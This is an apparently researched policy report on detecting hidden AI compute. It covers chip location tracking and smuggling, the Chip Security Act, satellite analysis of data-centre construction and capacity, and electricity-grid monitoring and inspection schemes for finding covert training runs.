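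On 30 November Nvidia said it would require its Fleet Intelligence tool for all neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out GPUs) outside the United States (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). It also said it would keep visiting customers' sites after delivery to check that its products were still there.

The system uses signal delay and data sent by the servers to check whether chips are in authorised places, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Customers can use the results to show their chips' identity and location in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls.

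Nvidia says the tool monitors more than 100,000 GPUs and that the number is growing. That number is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's total, which includes other companies' chips. Nvidia has not said what share of its own chips the tool monitors.

Voltgrid News lists several other things that Nvidia has not explained:

- when the requirement starts
- which generations of chip it covers
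- what happens to a company that refuses
- whether BIS will receive the data outside audits

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence relies on attestation, a signed report from the chip about itself. Nvidia reportedly supports this only on its two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, which would exclude the H100. Well-resourced adversaries could reportedly also make a chip appear to be in a permitted place.

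The requirement also applies only to neoclouds, so it does not seem to cover a manufacturer, university or government agency that buys its own servers. For neoclouds, the tool's usefulness will depend largely on what Nvidia does when a customer's chips stop reporting. Someone may have moved the chips to another country, but a network fault or a switched-off server could also be the cause. The tool could reveal diversions sooner if Nvidia or BIS visited the site whenever chips stopped reporting for a long time. Without such follow-up, it would mostly confirm the locations of chips whose owners were happy to report them.

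### How long diversion can go unnoticed

Chip smuggling is the closest thing to a real test of these methods, because the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China for years, giving smugglers strong reasons to hide their shipments.

In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dismissed reports that the company's most advanced chips were reaching China, saying there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" (*The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, 2026). He pointed out that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tonnes and said that buyers monitored themselves carefully. But on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. The paper adds that some chips had reached China through Southeast Asia, and that Nvidia's business had never required it to know where its chips ended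 up.

The two statements are almost 19 months apart. Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, publicly denied any diversion long after others had reported it, though the statements do not show when the smuggling began or when Nvidia first had evidence of it. In 19 months, a secret project could install a large cluster and train a model on it. In the earlier example of a 99,000-chip cluster, installation and training together took less than ten months.

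Weight is not much of an obstacle either. A Grace Blackwell rack holds 72 GPUs, so 100,000 GPUs would fill about 1,400 racks, which together would weigh less than 3,000 tonnes. That is a modest amount of freight, and the shipping companies that would carry it already move lawful servers every day.

The best-known case involves Megaspeed, a company in Singapore that bought from Nvidia. In December 2026 the US Justice Department unsealed an indictment accusing a Chinese electronics executive of conspiring to divert servers with Nvidia chips to China on Megaspeed's behalf, according to AP's *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026). CBS News' *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China* says the executive heads an unnamed Chinese electronics company. These are allegations, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

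News outlets reported on the investigation of Megaspeed before prosecutors unsealed the indictment. Gamers Nexus, which covers computer hardware, made a viewer-funded film about the wider black market in AI GPUs and compiled a timeline of smuggling reports.

Accounting by subtraction would be of little use in a case like the one prosecutors describe. A sale to a Singapore cloud company looks complete in the seller's books because the chips have an owner and a delivery address. The records become inaccurate only when somebody moves the chips without reporting it. Inspecting the address or requiring the chips to report their location would be more likely to reveal the move.

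The scale of smuggling is also hard to work out from the ownership figures. Epoch classifies the 1.12 million chips it attributes to China by owner, not by how the owner got them, so the total does not separate smuggled chips from lawfully purchased ones.

*Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang maintained at the Senate hearing that Nvidia had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards. He blamed leaks along a vast and complicated supply chain. Both could be true, since a seller can follow the rules on its own sales and still lose track of a chip after the second or third resale. Lawmakers want location checks to close this gap.

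### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a way to track the location of advanced AI chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes three methods in the draft: facility inspections, company statements, and location signals from the chips. The last method is the strictest and would require a GPU to signal its location when it comes online.

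The choice of method would matter a lot, because a company that had diverted chips would presumably be willing to sign a false statement. Inspections and signals give a regulator something to compare with the paperwork.

The bill is now close to becoming law. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, supported it and two related bills for the first time in early December 2026. All three are in the House's final version of the annual defence bill. On 9 December, the Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that Congress was on track to pass the defence bill within days. The president would then have to sign it. One of the other bills, the AI Overwatch Act, is meant to stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries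 of concern for at least 18 months. This would probably make smuggling more profitable and tracking more important.

The chip industry has opposed the tracking requirement. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called it "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when reporters asked about it. Nvidia's decision two weeks later to require Fleet Intelligence is better evidence that some form of tracking is practical, but it does not show that tracking would work against a state trying to defeat it.

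Some sellers worry more about delay. Martin quotes an executive at International Computer Concepts, a US server company with a base in Malaysia, as saying that honest customers who have already passed background checks now face another layer of compliance, partly because of new US rules on remote access to chips. He fears the rules could end up "vilifying an entire region", but he would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped his customers get approval. More companies might accept tracking if it made lawful exports faster.

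Nvidia has also objected to giving anyone remote control over its chips. In August 2025, it said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could exploit them (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). This is a strong argument against a remote off switch, since an attacker who gained control of it could shut down many data centres at once. It is weaker against location checks, which only need the chip to answer a message. But the two may be hard to keep separate. Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. A system would verify the licence before the chip could connect, which would be very like having an off switch.

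Location reports also raise privacy concerns. A US company, and through audits the US government, could learn where foreign customers keep their most valuable equipment. Scher and Thiergart consider the low accuracy of signal-delay checks an advantage here, because the checks could confirm that a chip is in a permitted country without revealing its exact address or letting inspectors into the building. The tool could be designed to report only that. Fleet Intelligence collects more because it also monitors the health of the machines, so a customer might reasonably ask who can see the other data.

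### Chips made in China

US law cannot make Chinese manufacturers add location checks to chips they sell in China, and Fleet Intelligence monitors only Nvidia chips. Huawei designs China's best-known AI chips, and the Chinese company SMIC makes them. These chips can go from the factory to a Chinese data centre without crossing a border, so there may be no customs declaration, export licence or foreign invoice to check.

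Outsiders can still estimate China's chip production from the equipment and memory it imports, but the estimate is imprecise because chipmakers rarely publish the percentage of chips that work. A wafer has room for about 60 chips the size of an H100, so 10,000 wafers yield 240,000 working chips if 40% work and 360,000 if 60% work. In this example, a plausible error in the percentage changes the estimate by 120,000 chips, which is more than an entire hidden cluster would contain.

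An agreement that included China could deal with this by placing inspectors in Chinese fabs. Only three of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include fab inspections, and their own analysis does not cover how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Until China agreed to inspections, foreign governments would have to rely on intelligence about its fabs and on finding the data centres where the chips ended up.

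## What shows from outside while a data centre is being built?

A large data centre is usually visible from above for months before it can train a model. Satellites can photograph any country without its permission, so images are one way to look for chips that no longer appear in sellers' records. They work best for large sites built on open ground. They are much less useful when a developer converts an existing building, and they show little about who is using the chips or why.

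### From cleared ground to running computers

Builders follow much the same order everywhere. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study by a trained imagery analyst, lists the stages visible from satellites: clearing the site, marking out the data hall, laying foundations, putting up the steel frame, adding the roof and walls, and installing the cooling and electrical equipment. The last stage is commissioning, when the operator tests everything and starts it up.

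Cleared ground is the earliest of these signs and the vaguest, because it could also be for a warehouse or a housing estate. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images at ten metres per pixel, which is sharp enough to show bare earth and new buildings. Low-resolution images arrive roughly every three days, according to Epoch AI, though cloud sometimes hides the ground. At OpenAI's site in Abilene, clearing began on 31 May 2024, about 16 months before the first building was running (Epoch AI, *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*).

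Once the foundations are laid, the floor of a data centre is visible from above only until the roof goes on. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that images of the open floor could help analysts estimate how many rows of racks the finished hall will hold. An observer who starts watching after the roof is on needs earlier images that someone else has kept.

Epoch AI usually assumes that a data centre's computers start running 150 days after its roof is finished, which may be too short for some sites. The first two buildings at Google's site in Nebraska took about six and eight months, according to Epoch's *Google Omaha*. These intervals are partly guesswork, because Epoch often has no direct evidence that a building is running and infers it from the age of the roof.

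Epoch AI's *Methodology* distinguishes a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory by the combination of cooling units, backup generators and a substation outside the building.

Cooling units are rectangular boxes with fans on top that stand around the building or on its roof. They arrive fairly late in construction. Abilene's first building had its chillers about three months before it was fully running. At xAI's second site in Tennessee, 121 chillers were in place only six weeks before the first group of chips came online, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*.

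Backup generators usually burn diesel and look like a row of long, plain boxes beside the building. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* describes workers installing them for eight buildings in late September 2025. Epoch estimates that four of those buildings were running by late December.

The substation, which brings in power from the grid, follows no fixed schedule. Abilene's first one dates from 2022, two years before the clearing began. Its larger one did not look complete until July 2026, when four buildings were already running. Lovely reports that most manufacturers take two to four years to deliver a large transformer, so the order for one may be an earlier clue than anything on the ground. Substations can also be hard to recognise. In the United States they are usually open yards of metal frames, but in China they are often inside a building.

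Some signs appear only once the computers are on. At Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, Epoch AI looked for coloured smears on the cooling fans, which show that the fans are turning, and for water vapour above the towers. It also treated parked cars at one building as evidence. These signs help to confirm that a site is working, but by then a training run may have started.

Heat might be a clearer sign that a data centre is running. In December 2025 the British company SatVu released a thermal image, with 3.5-metre pixels, of a bitcoin-mining data centre in Texas. Satellite Evolution Group's *SatVu releases first-of-its-kind thermal image revealing true operational activity* (2025) reports that heat from the site's cooling systems and substations is visible. Payload, a space news site, says such images could show a data centre coming online before its owner announces it. Heat alone would not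 show that a site is training AI, because bitcoin mines also give off plenty of it. The Federation of American Scientists still lists thermal imaging of data centres as a subject for future research.

### How long the work takes

Epoch's dates for six sites show how much the visible period varies. The power figures are for what Epoch calls IT power, which includes the computers but not cooling or other overheads.

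| Site | First visible work | First computers running | Time between | IT power at that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Omaha | November 2021 | April 2024 | 28 months | 79 MW |
| Huawei, Inner Mongolia | October 2023 | June 2025 | 20 months | 42 MW |
| Amazon, New Carlisle | February 2024 | June 2025 | 16 months | 398 MW |
| OpenAI, Abilene | May 2024 | September 2025 | 16 months | 103 MW |
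| xAI, Colossus 2 | February 2025 | October 2025 | 8 months | 239 MW |
| xAI, Colossus 1 | April 2024 | August 2024 | 4 months | 35 MW |

Size does not explain the differences in build time. New Carlisle opened with five times as much power as Omaha and took little more than half as long. The two fastest sites each used an existing building.

Colossus 1 is the hardest case for an observer. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the start of work to 24 April 2024, when a new road appeared beside a former Electrolux factory. By 2 September, 131 days later, the building held 100,000 H100-equivalents. Because the developer reused an existing building, most of the early signs, such as land clearing and a new shell, were missing, and hardly anyone would investigate a factory because of a new road. The 99,000-chip training run in the earlier example would take another 148 days, so a developer working at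 this speed could go from a new road to a finished model in a little over nine months.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* describes a site in Texas where land clearing began in August 2025. Eleven months later, the site still had no working computers, although Epoch expected it to reach 1,400 MW eventually.

Public accounts may date the start of a project later than satellite images do. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) puts the start of construction at New Carlisle in September 2024, seven months after satellites recorded the first clearing. The gap may only reflect different definitions of the start of construction, but anyone relying on the later date would have missed almost half of the time the project was visible.

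### How Epoch turns fans into chips

Epoch's researchers first collect the names of possible sites from company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases. For example, they learned of Amazon data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, from the New York Times. They looked through satellite images of the county until they found a large area of freshly cleared land, then matched the buildings there to those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. They sometimes find one site while searching for another, as when they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of a Meta data centre in Ohio.

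The next step is to buy sharper images and look for permits. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires an image in which each pixel covers about 30 centimetres of ground or less. The Federation of American Scientists says a recent high-resolution image costs between hundreds and several thousand dollars, so outside researchers cannot check a site very often.

Permits can supply details that the images lack. Diesel generators pollute the air, so a US data centre normally needs an air permit, and the application may include the address, the owner, blueprints and the number and size of the generators. The application may also appear well before the buildings are running. In May 2026 Amazon's project at New Carlisle had a new permit application for 14 more buildings, which Epoch does not expect to be running until March 2028. Satellite images had already shown the outline of that part of the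 site in February.

Permits are a good source for a regulator monitoring its country's companies as they build at home. They are much less useful for monitoring a foreign government, which can keep its files closed or exempt a secret project from filing. Even honest filings may not show how much power a site will use, because plans change and backup generators may cover only part of its needs.

Epoch then estimates the site's power from its cooling, since nearly all the electricity that goes into a computer comes out as heat. It has studied the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how much heat a unit of a given type and size can remove. The calculation is:

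IT power = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. To get the power of the whole facility, Epoch multiplies IT power by 1.2 for very large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, and by 1.4 for others, unless it has better information.

One of the buildings at Google's Omaha site has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch's model gives them a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit document offers a way to check this. It gives the towers a nominal flow of 144,480 gallons of water a minute, and by the industry's usual conversion every three gallons a minute can carry away 4,396 watts:

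144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 ≈ 211.7 million watts, or 211.7 MW

The two figures for cooling capacity differ by less than 1%, but the computers use much less power than either. Epoch lists only about 79 MW of IT power for each Omaha building. Spare cooling towers might account for some of the gap. Reading the 210.5 MW as computing power would overestimate the building's IT power by a factor of more than two and a half.

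To get from power to chips, Epoch has to know or guess which chips are inside. If nobody has disclosed them, it looks at what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. Abilene's first building has 103 MW of IT power and uses Nvidia B200 chips, which draw up to 1,200 watts each. Epoch's allowance for the rest of the server and the network multiplies that by 1.74:

103,000,000 ÷ (1,200 × 1.74) ≈ 49,000 chips

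Each B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s, so the building holds the equivalent of roughly 125,000 H100s. The same power would support only about 85,000 actual H100s.

The difference matters more in China. Epoch's figures imply about 1,240 H100-equivalents per megawatt at Abilene and about 480 at Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia. An analyst could therefore overestimate a Chinese building's computing capacity by a factor of two or three by mistaking Huawei chips for Nvidia's latest, or underestimate it by as much by assuming Huawei chips when the building holds smuggled Nvidia ones.

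### How accurate the estimates are

Manufacturers' specifications suggest that true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice Epoch AI's estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. The errors found so far have been smaller. Epoch's estimates were almost exact in the two cases where it could find the true capacity, and between 77% and 118% of the reference figure where it had only another estimate to compare against. But Epoch adjusted its model partly to fit these cases, so the errors at other sites might be larger.

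The largest error came from misidentifying the equipment. When Epoch applied its cooling-tower formula to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it got an estimate of 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The fans turned out to belong to air-cooled condensers, a different type of cooling equipment.

Using several sources makes such mistakes easier to catch. Epoch AI has six estimates of the total power of each building at Abilene, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. It could check its work on Colossus 2 against a document that SpaceX, which now owns the site, filed before selling shares to the public. The filing implies about 946 MW of IT power, while Epoch had estimated about 850 MW from the cooling and 900 MW from the gas turbines.

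Amazon's buildings are a bigger problem for the method. The New Carlisle data centre is large, but it cools its chips with outside air and has no external cooling units to count, so Epoch relied on air permits instead. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each rack, but a secret developer might accept older or less dense racks to have a building that reveals less from outside.

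### How much of the world's capacity Epoch has mapped

On 3 December 2026 Epoch estimated that its database covered 46% of the AI computing capacity in use worldwide, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. By that estimate, between 21% and 70% of the capacity is in buildings the database does not list.

The 46% is about three times the 15% of chips that Koopmanschap and Barten gave in mid-2026, probably mostly because the two figures describe different dates. When Epoch AI launched the database in November 2025, it covered 13 American sites with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered worldwide, a share Epoch AI rounded to 15%. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes the same percentage with the same date. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the 2025 version of the database, so they seem to have combined its launch figure with a separate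 count of chips.

The database has grown a great deal since then. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives its coverage in September 2026 as 44% of computing capacity, across 86 sites, and by late November Epoch AI listed 96 sites. Koopmanschap and Barten's percentage is a share of chips, whereas Epoch's measure counts a new chip for more than an old one. Very large new sites probably hold a disproportionate share of the newest chips, which would make coverage look higher by capacity than by number of chips.

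Neither percentage is a detection rate for secret sites. Epoch maps data centres that are mostly not hidden, and it relies on company announcements, news reports and published permits, all of which a covert developer would try to avoid. The missing 54% also doesn't show how much computing power is secret, because Epoch gives priority to the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. Epoch says that the many data centres below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing power.

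### Searching without a tip

Analysts would have to search satellite images to find a site that nobody has mentioned. The Federation of American Scientists concludes in a report that these images are poorly suited to finding data centres without prior leads, because even a very large one may look too much like other industrial buildings.

Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025) gives more reason for optimism. Clymer tested software that distinguishes images of data centres from images of other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it identified every test site above 10 MW, roughly the size of a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, but missed all four sites below 10 MW (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW).

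Cooling may explain why the results change at about that size. Cooling towers make economic sense only above roughly 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor, so a row of towers beside it would look odd. A 1 MW site can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or hotel.

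Still, the 10 MW figure comes from a single study, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. The software's perfect score on real data centres also doesn't show how many ordinary buildings it would flag by mistake. If a search covered a million buildings and wrongly flagged 1% of them, analysts would have 10,000 false alarms to check. They could narrow the list by looking only near large power lines or at buildings with recent construction. But nobody was trying to hide Clymer's test sites, and a developer who expected the search could choose a building that looked ordinary.

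### Checking a site that is already known

Images are more dependable when analysts know where to look. The Federation of American Scientists tested this on a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, which the developer Khazna planned as 20 halls of 5 MW each. In May 2024, five months before Khazna announced the start of the project, two fenced construction yards were visible, but nothing identified them as part of a data centre.

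The October 2024 announcement was accurate that work had begun. Khazna said in a press release on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the frame still looked incomplete in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". It first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, and later moved completion of the first phase to December 2026.

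Khazna overstated its progress. A covert developer would want to understate its own, but the same comparison could reveal that too. If a government told inspectors that a site was two years from completion, images of working chillers would be good evidence against that claim.

The Federation's other case is Colossus 1, where xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines. Aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35, which the Federation calls a clear violation. After residents complained, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October 2025 shows 12. The flight had a known target and a legal limit to check against. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that aircraft can see more detail than satellites and can view a building from the side, but a state can close its airspace to them.

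The Federation also used the images to judge the size of a new substation at Colossus. It looked about as large as one the local utility had labelled 150 MW, so the analyst inferred a similar capacity. The utility later reported capacities of 150 and 142 MW for the two. A substation's capacity shows how much power a site could draw from the grid, but the turbines at Colossus also supplied power. Other kinds of records are needed to find out how much electricity a site actually uses.

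### Owner, user and purpose

A change of user may not show in the images. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of the computing capacity at Colossus 1, which SpaceX owns. Epoch AI compared images from February and June and found no major changes except some solar panels. It knew about the new user only because Anthropic had announced the deal. Many such deals are secret. Epoch guesses that Google DeepMind uses the Omaha site, but marks this as speculative.

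The owner is sometimes easier to identify. A permit may name the company that owns the building, and when a company builds many similar data centres, as Amazon does, they can become recognisable from above. But the building's owner may not own the chips. A secret project could also use a contractor's standard design and keep its own name off the paperwork.

Images give only a rough idea of a data centre's purpose. At Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, only two of the three zones have the heavy cooling that AI chips need, which suggests that the third is for ordinary computing. But images cannot show whether a site is for training or inference.

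## Can electricity use reveal hidden computing power?

Electricity records can reveal AI sites that are too small for satellites to pick out, because even a few AI chips use a lot of power around the clock. The records are most useful to a government checking its own grid, because outsiders usually cannot read a rival's meters. A site that generates its own power may not appear in the records.

The most detailed study of the idea is Parshall's, the source of the earlier estimate of how long a secret training run could last. It focuses mainly on well-funded private developers who might spread a run across many small sites.

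### Why AI chips stand out

Most businesses use much more electricity by day than by night. A training run keeps its chips busy at all hours, and a developer who switched them off at night would need more chips or more time. Engineers measure this steadiness with the load factor:

load factor = average load ÷ peak load

A shop that averages 50 kW and peaks at 100 kW has a load factor of 0.5, which is typical of a business. A site that draws the same power day and night has a load factor of 1.

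The load is also large for the space it occupies. Nvidia rates an H100 chip at 700 watts, but a server with eight of them is rated at 10.2 kW because it also powers processors, memory and fans. In practice, training uses about 80% of that, or roughly 1 kW per chip. Cooling adds 30% to 110%, and Parshall assumes 60%.

| Site | Servers only | With cooling | US households using as much |
|---|---|---|---|
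| One server (8 H100s) | 8 kW | 13 kW | about 10 |
| 16 H100s | 16 kW | 26 kW | about 20 |
| 2,048 H100s | 2 MW | 3.3 MW | about 2,700 |
| 20,000 H100s | 20 MW | 32 MW | about 26,000 |

Scher and colleagues set the limit for unmonitored sites at 16 H100s. Newer chips do the same work with less power. One server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips has slightly more computing capacity than 16 H100s, but draws only about 18 kW with cooling.

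### How far up the grid a small site is visible

Power plants send electricity over high-voltage transmission lines to substations, which pass it to feeders, the lines that serve a neighbourhood. Transformers then lower the voltage for each customer or group of customers. The further a measuring point is from the site, the more electricity use by other customers it includes.

| Point on the grid | Share of the load from a 16-chip site |
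|---|---|
| 115 kV transmission line | about 0.1% |
| Distribution substation | 0.03% to 0.3% |
| Feeder | about 1% of one of its three wires at peak, 3% to 5% at the daytime minimum |
| Transformer serving a business | 1% or more |
| Transformer serving a few homes | from half its capacity to more than all of it |

The United States has about 200,000 feeders, and most have an instrument that monitors the current for faults. Parshall used recordings from two campuses to test whether such readings could reveal a 16-chip site switching on, which would raise the load by 26 kW. At a Caltech meter carrying about 1 MW, ordinary equipment caused daytime jumps of 30 to 53 kW, which would hide the jump from the site. At night, the site's jump was seven or eight times the usual noise, but only about 1.3 times the largest ordinary jumps. On a noisier line at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, it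 did not stand out even at night.

A utility can remove some of this noise with an energy balance, which subtracts the use recorded by customers' meters from the power entering part of the grid. The remainder is losses and any unmetered load. On the Caltech network, this made the site's start-up five to seven times as large as the usual noise, even in the daytime. Nobody has tried the method for this purpose on an ordinary feeder, where more than a thousand customers may have meters that report only every 15 minutes or every hour. The method would miss the start-up of a site that was already running when monitoring began.

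False alarms are a bigger problem for a national search, where one a day on each feeder would add up to about six million a month. Parshall expects feeder data to reveal almost any small site with its own meter, but the evidence is stronger for readings from the customer's meter. In the campus tests, a site that was obvious in one building's readings could be invisible a few levels up the network.

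### Sites with their own meter

Parshall considers homes very unlikely hiding places because a 16-chip site would use about 20 times as much power as an average household and would probably need a second air conditioner running all year. That leaves about 20 million commercial meters and 1 million industrial meters in the United States. About 85% of the commercial meters are smart meters, which can record use at least hourly.

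A search could start with buildings that use a lot of power. Parshall used a 2018 government survey of 6,436 commercial buildings, which represent 5.9 million nationally, to estimate that about 943,000 use more than 25 kW on average. The search could then narrow the list by load factor, which is average power use divided by peak use. Among 796 measured buildings that averaged at least 50 kW, only six had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. A government computer model of the country's buildings contains only about 7 or 8 such buildings out of 492,000.

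If the measured share held across the country, inspectors would have about 3,700 such buildings to check. That estimate is uncertain because the measured buildings are mostly universities and public buildings, which may be less likely to run all night than cold stores or telephone exchanges. The model probably errs in the opposite direction, since its buildings have more uneven loads than real ones. Both sources also leave out buildings that average less than 50 kW. A 16-chip site uses only about 25 kW, so the sources are better evidence for finding sites with 32 chips or more.

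Koopmanschap and Barten are more pessimistic. They argue that a site using 100 kW would blend in with millions of US businesses that run refrigeration, telecom equipment or other machines day and night. The 2018 survey does not support a number that large, since fewer than a million commercial buildings average even 25 kW.

Their argument is stronger for larger sites. A steady load of 10 MW could come from a smelter, a chip factory, a paper mill, a hospital campus or a cryptocurrency mine. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. The size of the load therefore cannot show that a site is used for AI, but a regulator could visit customers this large one by one.

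### Sites inside a larger customer's load

A small computing site is harder to find if it shares a meter with a larger customer, such as a factory. Parshall assumes that a utility would notice the site if it used more than a fifth of the customer's power. On that assumption, about 235,000 US customers could hide a 16-chip site, but fewer than a thousand could hide one with 2,048 chips. Only about fifty industrial sites could hide 20,000 chips, and inspectors could visit all of them.

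For smaller sites, Parshall calculates how many random inspections would be needed to find at least one within two years:

inspections = N × [1 − (1 − g)^(1/S)]

N is the number of possible hosts, S is the number of secret sites and g is the desired chance of finding at least one. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 131 sites with 16 chips each. For a 95% chance of success, the calculation is:

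235,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/131)) ≈ 5,300

That is about 2,650 inspections a year, compared with about 30,000 by OSHA, the US workplace safety agency. The table gives yearly inspections for other cases, with the number of secret sites in brackets.

| Training run | 16-chip sites | 128-chip sites | 2,048-chip sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 24,112 (13 sites) | 8,239 (2 sites) | 329 (1 site) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2,649 (131 sites) | 1,627 (18 sites) | 329 (1 site) |
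| 10^27 FLOP | 267 (1,313 sites) | 181 (174 sites) | 77 (12 sites) |

Larger runs are easier to find because they need more sites, and inspectors only have to find one. The table assumes that inspectors know how large the sites are. If they did not, they would need about 800 inspections a year for a run of 10^27 FLOP, 6,700 for 10^26 and 40,000 for 10^25.

The method is least practical for the smallest runs. Scher and colleagues' limit of 10^24 FLOP is below the range that Parshall's figures cover. A two-year run at that limit would need only two 16-chip sites. By the same formula, finding one of them would take about 90,000 inspections a year, three times as many as OSHA conducts.

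The figures also assume that inspectors always recognise a secret site when they visit it. If they missed it half the time, finding a run spread over many sites would take twice as many inspections. Parshall tested the assumption that utilities would notice the more conspicuous sites. A simple check for a 20% rise in monthly electricity use that lasted six months missed 17% to 26% of these sites, which would roughly double the number of inspections again. With both problems, finding a 10^26 run on 16-chip sites would take about 10,600 inspections a year. That is only about a third as many as OSHA carries out, although governments would need to train people for the work.

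Random inspections could also find a large network fairly early. If inspections began when training did and were planned to give a 95% chance of finding at least one site within two years, inspectors would have an even chance of finding the first site within about six months. That would leave about 18 months of a two-year run, though inspectors would still have to find enough of the other sites to stop it.

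### What utilities have found

Sacramento's public utility spent about a decade searching its records for homes where people might be growing cannabis. Several times a year, police asked it to check the records of all 650,000 customers for high electricity use and suspicious hourly patterns, according to EFF, a digital rights group that challenged the programme in court. The utility sent police more than 33,000 tips.

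The utility's threshold for suspicion fell from 7,000 kWh a month in 2014 to 2,800 in 2023, according to court filings that Parshall cites. Privacy Guides' *California Court Ends Smart Meter Dragnet Surveillance Program* (2025) reports that the utility's analysts admitted air conditioning, heat pumps or a large house could explain high use. The number of tips therefore doesn't show how many were correct. A 16-chip site would use about 19,000 kWh a month, so a search for AI chips could use a much higher threshold and flag far fewer innocent households.

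Theft was a bigger problem in British Columbia, where cannabis growers were stealing about 850 million kWh a year from the provincial utility, BC Hydro, by the early 2010s. Parshall estimates from police records of the growers' lights that there were 3,000 to 4,800 such sites, each with 20 to 32 kW of lighting. Counting the power used for cooling and ventilation would give fewer sites, each using more electricity. BC Hydro reported that it cut the theft by more than 80%.

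BC Hydro credited the 80% cut in theft to its whole smart-meter programme, which included customers' meters and closer analysis of transformers as well as measurements on the feeders. Most of the feeder measurements came late. Theft had been falling since 2012, but the utility only began adding data from feeder equipment to its theft detection system in October 2014. It introduced energy balancing across its feeders a year or two later, and by December 2015 it had about 9,100 measuring points.

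An energy balance also detects only unmetered electricity, so a secret AI developer who paid the bill would not create a gap between the power supplied and the power billed. Even after electricity theft was cut by 80%, it still averaged about 19 MW, enough to run more than 700 of Parshall's 16-chip sites.

Cryptocurrency mining may be a closer comparison because its computers also run day and night. In Iran, the head of the state grid company said officials had seized 240,000 mining machines, which had used about 800 MW, over three years. Another official estimated that 700,000 were still running. If both figures are right, officials had found only about a quarter of the machines. The reports do not explain how officials found them, so electricity data may have helped little.

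In most of the cases Parshall collected, people were stealing power or paying household rates for a business, so the utility had a financial reason to investigate. A utility would have no such reason to investigate an AI developer paying the normal business rate, so a regulator would have to order the search.

### Orders placed before the chips run

Utilities and equipment makers have records of a large data centre long before it uses much power. A developer who wants grid electricity has to request a connection, and the utility then studies whether it can supply the load. In November 2026, two enquiries about possible data centres were entering this stage at Sacramento's utility, according to CBS News' *SMUD discusses policies for large data centers*. A regulator could learn of a project at this point, even if builders had not yet cleared any land.

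The developer or utility must also order transformers. *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) cites a survey by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, which found average waits of 128 weeks for large power transformers and 144 weeks for the largest units, which connect power plants to the grid. A Chinese news report, *美国电网设备短缺加剧 变压器交货周期创历史新高* (CFi.CN, 2026), dates these figures to the second quarter of 2025. In November 2026, *Short supplies of crucial equipment stymie changes to US electricity grid* (Seattle DJC) reported that an order could still take more than three years.

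These waits could give an observer a lot of extra warning. In the earlier example, 99,000 chips start training in June 2028 and finish in late October. If the site needed a new transformer by the start of training and the wait was 128 weeks, someone would have to order it in December 2025. An observer who recognised that order would have about 34 months of warning before training finished, compared with 19 months for one who spotted the construction in April 2027.

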